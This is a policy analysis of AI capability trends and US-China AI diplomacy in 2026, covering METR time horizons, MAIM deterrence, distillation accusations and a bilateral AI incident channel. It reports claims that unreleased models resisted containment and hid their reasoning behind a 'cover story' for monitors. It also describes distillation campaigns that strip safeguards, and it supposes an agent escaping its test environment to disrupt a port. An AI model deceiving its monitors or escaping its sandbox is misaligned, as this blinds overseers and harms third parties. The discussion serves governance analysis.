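The best-known measure of pace comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people attempt each task, and for most tasks the average time of those who succeed gives the task's length, t. A model then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

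chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b describes how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

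Trump and Xi met in May 2026 and again in November, six months apart. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in that time. If the best model could do an eight-hour task at the first meeting, it could do a 25-hour task at the second. Officials relying on the old trend of doubling every seven months would have expected about 14 hours.

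| Period | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, May to November 2026 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| One year, roughly the time it took to negotiate the Lima statement | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Three years, roughly the UN expert group's last mandate on autonomous weapons | 35 times | 1,024 times |

Nobody has seen the faster rate last for three years, so the bottom row is only an extrapolation. The middle row is more troubling for diplomats, because a year is a short time for negotiations.

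### What the time horizon leaves out

As METR (2026) stresses, a 27-hour horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model works alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so someone who already knew the software might need far less than 27 hours.

On tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker less than the 50 percent figure suggests.

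Most of the tasks concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measure is therefore fairly relevant to finding flaws in software, but much less relevant to planning a military campaign.

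The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months, which is probably acceptable for defence planning.

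Each doubling of the AI time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth looked more impressive than it was.

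A more damaging criticism is that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged the benchmarks by about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the lag may be getting longer. A government that relied on the benchmark trend could therefore become too alarmed and act hastily.

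### Real leaps or fast trends

Epoch AI's index measures capability more broadly than METR's tasks do. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. That was about five months ahead of the trend, which implied a score of about 168, and at the top of the 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI fitted the trend line to record-setting models released up to June and re-estimates old scores as new results arrive.

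The best candidate for a real discontinuity in general ability came earlier, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. The fitted line for reasoning models starts on that date nearly 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, and then climbs more steeply. Extending the old line to November 2026 would have given an expected score of about 146. In an earlier study, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to four measures of progress and tested them on held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

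An index of general ability can also hide a large jump in a single skill. Claude Mythos was far better than its predecessor at writing exploits, but a gain like that would barely change a score averaged over many tests, even though that skill may be the one that matters to a defence ministry.

Specialists have also had trouble keeping up with the pace of progress. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model had scored about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. By November METR's figure had risen to 27 hours. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the January guess may have been better than it looked in March after one surprising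 result.

The fear is that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, pushing progress above its trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of that research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

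A few weeks later, METR's study of Anthropic reached a different conclusion. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Google and Anthropic may simply differ, and a modest acceleration at one company might look like "no significant" acceleration at the other. Much of the METR study is redacted, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

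On this evidence, most of what surprised governments in 2025 and 2026 was a fast trend they had not followed. Better forecasting would help with that, but it would help much less if AI has begun to accelerate its own development, because the past trend would then be a poor guide.

### Models that governments cannot see

Forecasts based on public models also leave out models that companies have not released. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models were hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Staff were debating whether to keep future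 frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

Much of the report fits what was already public, though its sources are anonymous and people who want their employer to slow down have a reason to stress the danger. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

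A foreign government that follows public test results is therefore learning about older models. If the best internal models are six months ahead of the public ones and METR's rate holds, the internal models' time horizon is already about three times longer. Testing adds further delay, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. METR also skips some releases and warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Washington is better placed than Beijing because it can question American companies directly, but it still depends on them to tell it what to look for.

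Tests can also mislead the companies themselves. Researchers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before acting. According to Mills's sources, some of the most advanced internal models have concealed their reasoning or produced a "cover story" to satisfy the people watching. If a model can do that, its developer may underestimate its capabilities, and a promise to warn other countries about new capabilities would not cover the ones the developer had missed.

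If Anthropic keeps a dangerous model inside the company, criminals can't misuse it directly, but Chinese intelligence might see an American breakthrough being kept secret for American use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argued that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if it believed the rival was close to a decisive breakthrough. The paper was by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, although the Trump administration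 later used the word as a name for AI itself.

The argument is that a country with sole control of superintelligent AI might be able to disarm its rivals, perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons, and that everyone might suffer if it lost control of the AI. Its rivals would want to stop the project in either case. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expected this response would not bid for dominance.

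Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this already roughly described relations among the great powers. They wanted governments to make the stand-off more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics doubted that a government would know when to act. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, argued that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch, and that sabotage is far less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. For example, if a rival has a 60 percent chance of noticing a project in time and a 50 percent chance of then stopping it, the project has a 70 percent chance of surviving, and a determined leader might accept those odds.

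David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, argued that MAIM needs a trigger that both sides recognise. The obvious candidate is the point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but that point is vague, and a state that waits for it may already be too late. The disagreement between Google's report and METR's study of Anthropic supports this objection, since even people with inside access did not agree on whether research had sped up.

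Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether such threats would be stabilising. MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on a guess about the future, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. The target may also be a nuclear power that treats the bombing of a data centre as an act of war. This brings back the incentive to strike early that deterrence is supposed to remove. Sabotage might also only delay a developer, which could start again if it had copies of its model elsewhere.

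The strongest reply is that satellites can spot the enormous data centres that leading AI projects need, and that AI companies are poorly protected against spies. Both points are true of the largest projects, but R1 came close to the frontier with much less computing than American officials were watching for, so a search for giant data centres could miss a breakthrough that depends on a better method. MAIM is fairly convincing as a prediction of what frightened governments might try, but to keep them calm it would require them to know a great deal about each other's laboratories.

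### The Qiushi essay

American participants in the 2024 Geneva talks said Chinese officials had treated runaway AI as an academic worry. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

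The party uses *Qiushi* to tell its members how to think about policy, so the journal's editors would not have printed such a warning casually, though an essay is not a government decision. A sceptic in Washington could reasonably add that a country five months behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. But events during 2026 had also given Beijing grounds for alarm, including the Hugging Face break-in and its exclusion from Mythos.

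The essay also suggests that China fears more than American dominance. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, it hardly matters to Beijing whether the developer was American or Chinese. Sabotaging a rival's project would not reduce the same danger in China's own laboratories, but a warning from the rival about what went wrong might.

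## The Beijing summit of May 2026 and the dispute over talking

The second Trump administration spent more than a year denouncing AI regulation and showed little interest in discussing AI risks with China. Both positions softened after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came away alarmed from a meeting with the heads of America's largest banks and advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. AI companies protested, and in early May the White House assured them that any review would be voluntary. In June, Trump signed an executive order that ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes as 30 days of voluntary oversight before a model's release.

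Officials who worried about American AI models had reason to worry about Chinese ones too, and before Trump's visit to Beijing they quietly explored setting up an emergency channel with the Chinese government. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that on 10 May one of them told reporters the leaders' meeting was a chance to "open up a conversation" about such a channel. The administration still wanted to win the AI race, and Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was ahead. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

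### The reported agenda

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering regular meetings on AI. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists the subjects as unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Neither government confirmed the report, and Reuters could not verify it at the time (*US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*). China's foreign ministry told reporters before the summit that it had no specific information to release, according to Fudan University. The Wire China noted after the summit that the list of subjects was still unofficial.

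If the list was accurate, it suited Washington better than Beijing. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so limits on open-source tools would mainly affect Chinese companies. No item dealt directly with Mythos, the closed American model that had prompted the talks. The list also left out hacking by governments, although Axios pointed out that both countries were testing what the most advanced models could do in an attack, potentially against each other.

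Beijing's priorities were very different. In July, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) cited analysts who thought China most wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future American models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

### Why finance officials led

Bessent led the American preparations, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, took part for Beijing. There were practical reasons to involve finance officials, although autonomous weapons are an unusual subject for them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had moved to an advisory council in March, while the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI. Bessent told CNBC (2026) that he had met China's vice premier eight or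 nine times. His department was also working with the 11 largest American banks on the weaknesses that new models might expose. In June, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026), he called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy" and "the point person" on economic relations with China.

The choice affected what the talks were likely to cover. A treasury secretary can speak with authority about criminals attacking banks, but the Pentagon decides how much autonomy to give a drone. The choice also meant that the same people would negotiate over AI, tariffs and soybeans, so they could more easily trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

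Chips were a partial exception, because the Commerce Department licenses their export. During the summit, CNBC asked Bessent about a report that the US government had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. He said this was "news to me".

### What each government said afterwards

Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May. On the first day Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He said Washington could discuss AI with the Chinese "because we are in the lead", and that it would write American values into its best practices and "roll those out to the world".

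Trump was vaguer, saying on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other", as transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

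The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, mentions 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question from state television that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* observed that Washington had issued nothing similar.

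The American silence probably did not mean that Washington disputed the agreement. Bessent ranked the planned talks on AI protocols among the summit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American fact sheet may have left out the talks because they had not started and it was addressed to American workers, farmers and industry.

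The two descriptions differed more in scope. Bessent's protocol concerned third parties, so it would leave both governments free to use AI against each other. Guo spoke of promoting AI's "development" as well as improving its governance, and ruled no subject out. A delegate could reasonably take that wording to include chips, which the Chinese delegation had brought up in Geneva in 2024.

### From May to early September

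Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. On 21 July Chen reported, citing five people familiar with the plans, that the governments would instead meet in September. It would be their first official dialogue on AI since Trump's return to office. Chinese authorities had not yet decided which ministries would send people.

Relations on AI got worse while the officials prepared. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", a risk he ranked above safety or job losses. By July Washington was considering restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to China's most powerful models, amid concern about what Mythos could do.

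Go-betweens helped prepare for the dialogue. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese officials on American proposals. Under one proposal, Washington would ask AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, which would require very little of either government. The Americans also wanted to discuss how to monitor such attacks, and worried that a Chinese company would build a model as capable as Mythos.

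Beijing seemed keener on the meeting than Washington, at least in public. Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the AI talks were important, and saw them as a major result for the leaders' summit on 24 September. The US Treasury said in one version of Chen's story that no meeting was planned, and in another that the two sides "may meet in October".

At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina at the start of September, China unexpectedly signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages rules written specifically for AI. China has some of the world's most detailed AI regulations, so its signature is better evidence of its wish for good relations before the summit than of its policy at home.

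### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China was also building its own forum. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed up to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in the city. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. Xi used the conference to present China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries. He also criticised nations that put their own security above that of others, which Quartz (2026) says people took as a reference to American chip controls.

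Quartz describes the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 35 members. The membership figures are a poor guide to which side has more support, because Pax Silica is largely about securing chip and AI supply chains, and a government could want that as well as cheap Chinese models.

The organisation is partly a fallback for Beijing, which would still host an international body if its talks with Washington failed. It also fits China's long-standing position that a few rich countries should not write the rules. In June the foreign ministry said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). But the Americans see the organisation as a rival, so it has no obvious way to influence what American companies build, and those companies' models worried Beijing most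 in 2026.

### Whether talking helps

Some supporters of talks value them mainly as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also quotes Chu asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this candid argument might well decide not to take part in talks.

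Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, makes the same accusation against China. She told reporters before the summit that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings primarily "to gather information about the United States". She still favours engagement, and suggests judging China's seriousness by whether it sends technical experts. Some information-gathering by both sides is probably useful, because a false fear that a rival has made a breakthrough is itself dangerous.

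The case for talking about accidents requires less trust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who also worries that a malfunction could be mistaken for an attack, proposes joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. After the Hugging Face and Australian incidents, the risk was hard to dismiss as theoretical. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. A warning system would not help against an attack ordered by either side.

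MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay technical. Specialists from each country would meet regularly to explain how they test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce the danger. Neither country would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" work. The Carnegie Endowment credits China with a flexible system of mandatory registration and testing that did not dramatically slow innovation. China could contribute its experience of running that system, which may be more useful to Americans than the tests themselves because China's early rules were meant mainly to control information online.

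A technical exchange has limits where the stakes are highest. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid reveals a fair amount about how to do it, so each government would hold back its best tests. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list of risks also leaves out autonomous weapons. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they quote, wants the governments to define red lines on cyber operations, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think defining them will have to wait until the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

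The opposite worry is that Beijing would use the talks to catch up. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, makes this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks China was about eight months behind in May, believed it could close the gap and saw safety talks as a way to get American technology. He cites Beijing's behaviour in 2024 and its long resistance to arms control. He would allow talks limited to safety, but combine them with much tighter chip controls until the American lead reached 18 or 24 months and China was frightened enough to bargain.

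McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means American models are 4 times as capable, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. China might respond to the prospect of such a gap by negotiating, or it might act before the gap opened, as declining powers sometimes have. McGuire does not explain why negotiation is more likely. He also argues that any agreement now would be "impossible to verify", but expects that with a larger American lead China would comply for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. This expectation relies heavily on a detection method that nobody has described.

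The summit also provided little evidence that China gets chips by talking about safety. Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, months before any AI dialogue. The licences allowed each of the ten or so buyers up to 75,000 chips, roughly 750,000 in all, but none had shipped by the time Trump left Beijing. CSIS attributes this to Chinese restrictions on buying them. The Fudan researchers blame American conditions, including a requirement to send the chips through the United States for testing, which made Beijing fear tampering. China was not hurrying to buy the chips on offer, though it may have been waiting for better terms.

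American politicians did not divide neatly by party over whether to hold talks. Semafor reported that Republican senator James Lankford favoured them and Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, while another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, feared they would lead to the theft of intellectual property.

The Chinese objection is nearly the opposite of McGuire's. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and testing, but warns that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security threats. Cai believes China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. Bessent's promise to roll out American values to the world strongly supports this argument. So does Washington's order in June that Anthropic deny its newest models to every foreign national.

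But a government can restrict technology for genuine security reasons. Companies use chips to train the models that both countries fear, and Beijing itself was considering limiting foreign access to Chinese models. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. If Chinese officials bring that view to the talks, every safety meeting will turn into a negotiation about export controls, as McGuire predicted.

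### The distillation accusation

A dispute in September tested whether the governments could keep their rivalry separate from their risk talks. It concerned distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong AI model, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The developer gets much of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research behind it. Companies routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

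On 23 April, three weeks before the Beijing summit, the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, just over two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency repeated the charge in far more detail, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

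The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how this supposedly worked. The companies opened accounts under false pretences and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the requests' origin. When an American provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. They sometimes asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to recover steps that its developer keeps hidden. Moonshot allegedly collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models for its Kimi series. On Beijing's role, the agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

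China's foreign ministry rejected the claims as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In a longer answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The comparison is weak, because Chinese developers publish those models for others to build on, whereas the six companies are accused of using disguised accounts to get round a ban. Xinhua's account of the statement includes no reply to the accusation about disguised accounts.

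Distillation raises safety concerns as well as commercial ones. The White House argued in its April memo that distillation strips out a model's safeguards, so a copy could have the original's hacking skills without its refusals. Washington had a fair reason to want the subject on the agenda for the AI talks, but to Beijing the request would have looked like a commercial complaint presented as a safety concern.

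The accusation did not stop the talks. The commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that China was still willing to discuss AI. By 24 September it had announced that the first dialogue had taken place during trade consultations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Sanctions on the six companies would have tested the talks more than an advisory. The same ministry also spoke for the trade consultations, which now included AI, so only its own restraint kept the two disputes separate.

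## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

During trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week both governments had announced a line for such warnings, though neither had explained how it would work.

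### From New York to the White House

Bessent described his idea as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. He told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the same condition Washington had set for the 2024 Geneva talks.

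Chinese officials disclosed little. Trade negotiator Li Chenggang called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The official Chinese summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention alerts. On 24 September, hours before the summit, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun to confirm that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline, as Bessent had reportedly said. Guo referred the reporter to what China had already published on the trade talks and to the responsible department, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*. The commerce ministry confirmed that day that a first AI dialogue had taken place, but Global Times reported nothing from the ministry about a hotline.

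Beijing may have been saving the announcement for Xi. It may also have been undecided, since Stanciuc reported after the New York talks that the two sides had agreed only to meet again about AI, with no date, place or format.

Trump then seemed to rule out the whole idea. On the morning of the summit he posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He also claimed that China took the same position. Hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). According to the Chinese readout of their meeting, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries would continue their dialogue and act to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

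### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's list of outcomes followed the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh of eight. The AI passages in both documents are only a few lines long. The American wording below is from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

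| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

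The sentences match so closely that officials probably negotiated one text and each government inserted its own term for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's list uses "AI" throughout, and so did Guo when he answered questions two days later.

The difference in names is harmless if everyone remembers that SI is only the administration's word for AI. But an official who took "SI incidents" literally might think the channel was only for the most advanced systems, even though a cheap open-weight model can also shut down a port. A Chinese summary in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents", which could be read more broadly, to include break-ins by human hackers who merely had help from AI. This is a magazine's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of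 the channel's scope. The governments could settle both questions by agreeing on one definition.

Unlike "in November", the wording "by November" would have allowed an earlier meeting. Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently counted New York as the first. The Korea Times took the date to mean the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, where human control of weapons also came up.

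Neither list of outcomes includes Xi's phrase about human control or mentions autonomous weapons, hacking by governments or the testing of new models. The Chinese list says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) treats this as a separate track from the AI channel. If an American drone fired on a Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake, the military line would seem the natural one to use. But if a Pentagon cyber agent strayed into a Chinese hospital's network, either line could apply, and each office might assume the other was dealing with it.

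### Trump's objection to guardrails

Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up", but they conflict less than the posts suggest. An incident channel does not require any company to slow down, submit a model for testing or give up a product, so a president can reject limits on AI development and still want one. Trump's stated worry was that new guardrails would make the United States lose its lead, and an incident channel poses little threat to that lead.

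Under his alternative, the Justice Department can prosecute a developer months after an accident, but it can't reassure Beijing on the night of the accident that the attack on its network was not deliberate. Trump's remarks may also weaken the channel, because a Chinese official who receives an American warning has to judge whether the US government takes such warnings seriously, and the president has publicly made light of the subject.

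China did not share Trump's position, despite what he claimed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington as well (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The US therefore seems to regard the dialogue as about as far as AI diplomacy should go, and China seems to regard it as one part of a larger effort. The two governments can exchange warnings without settling this difference, but it is likely to cause trouble as soon as either proposes adding to the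 dialogue.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, a week before he left for Shenzhen. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he also wanted a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

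EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no date for the channel to open and no details of how anyone would handle an alert. So almost seven weeks after the summit, the channel was still a plan. China's published summary did not mention testing or human judgment as subjects for the dialogue.

The American proposal in September covered national security incidents in general, which could include an attack that a government had detected but not caused. By November each country was to report on "its models". This division is sensible when a company runs its model on its own computers, because the company can see what the model did, but it works badly for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank, the Chinese government may know nothing about it and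 would have good reason to deny that the model was still China's.

The part about testing is modest, because each government can ignore the best practices they exchange, and Washington's own review of new models is voluntary. In the Caixin article, two weeks after the speech, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next address what developers should be required to do before they release a system. MacCarthy and Schonander would not go that far, since they object to treating the dialogue as a negotiation over mutual limits. An alert line requires less of both governments than the red lines Paul Triolo wants, but it still needs its own rules.

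### What a working channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent and the agent escapes its test environment. It enters the computers that schedule cargo at the Chinese port of Ningbo and starts changing passwords, and cranes stop. Chinese technicians trace the activity to servers in Virginia. A warning would help only if several people who have never met did the right things in the right order.

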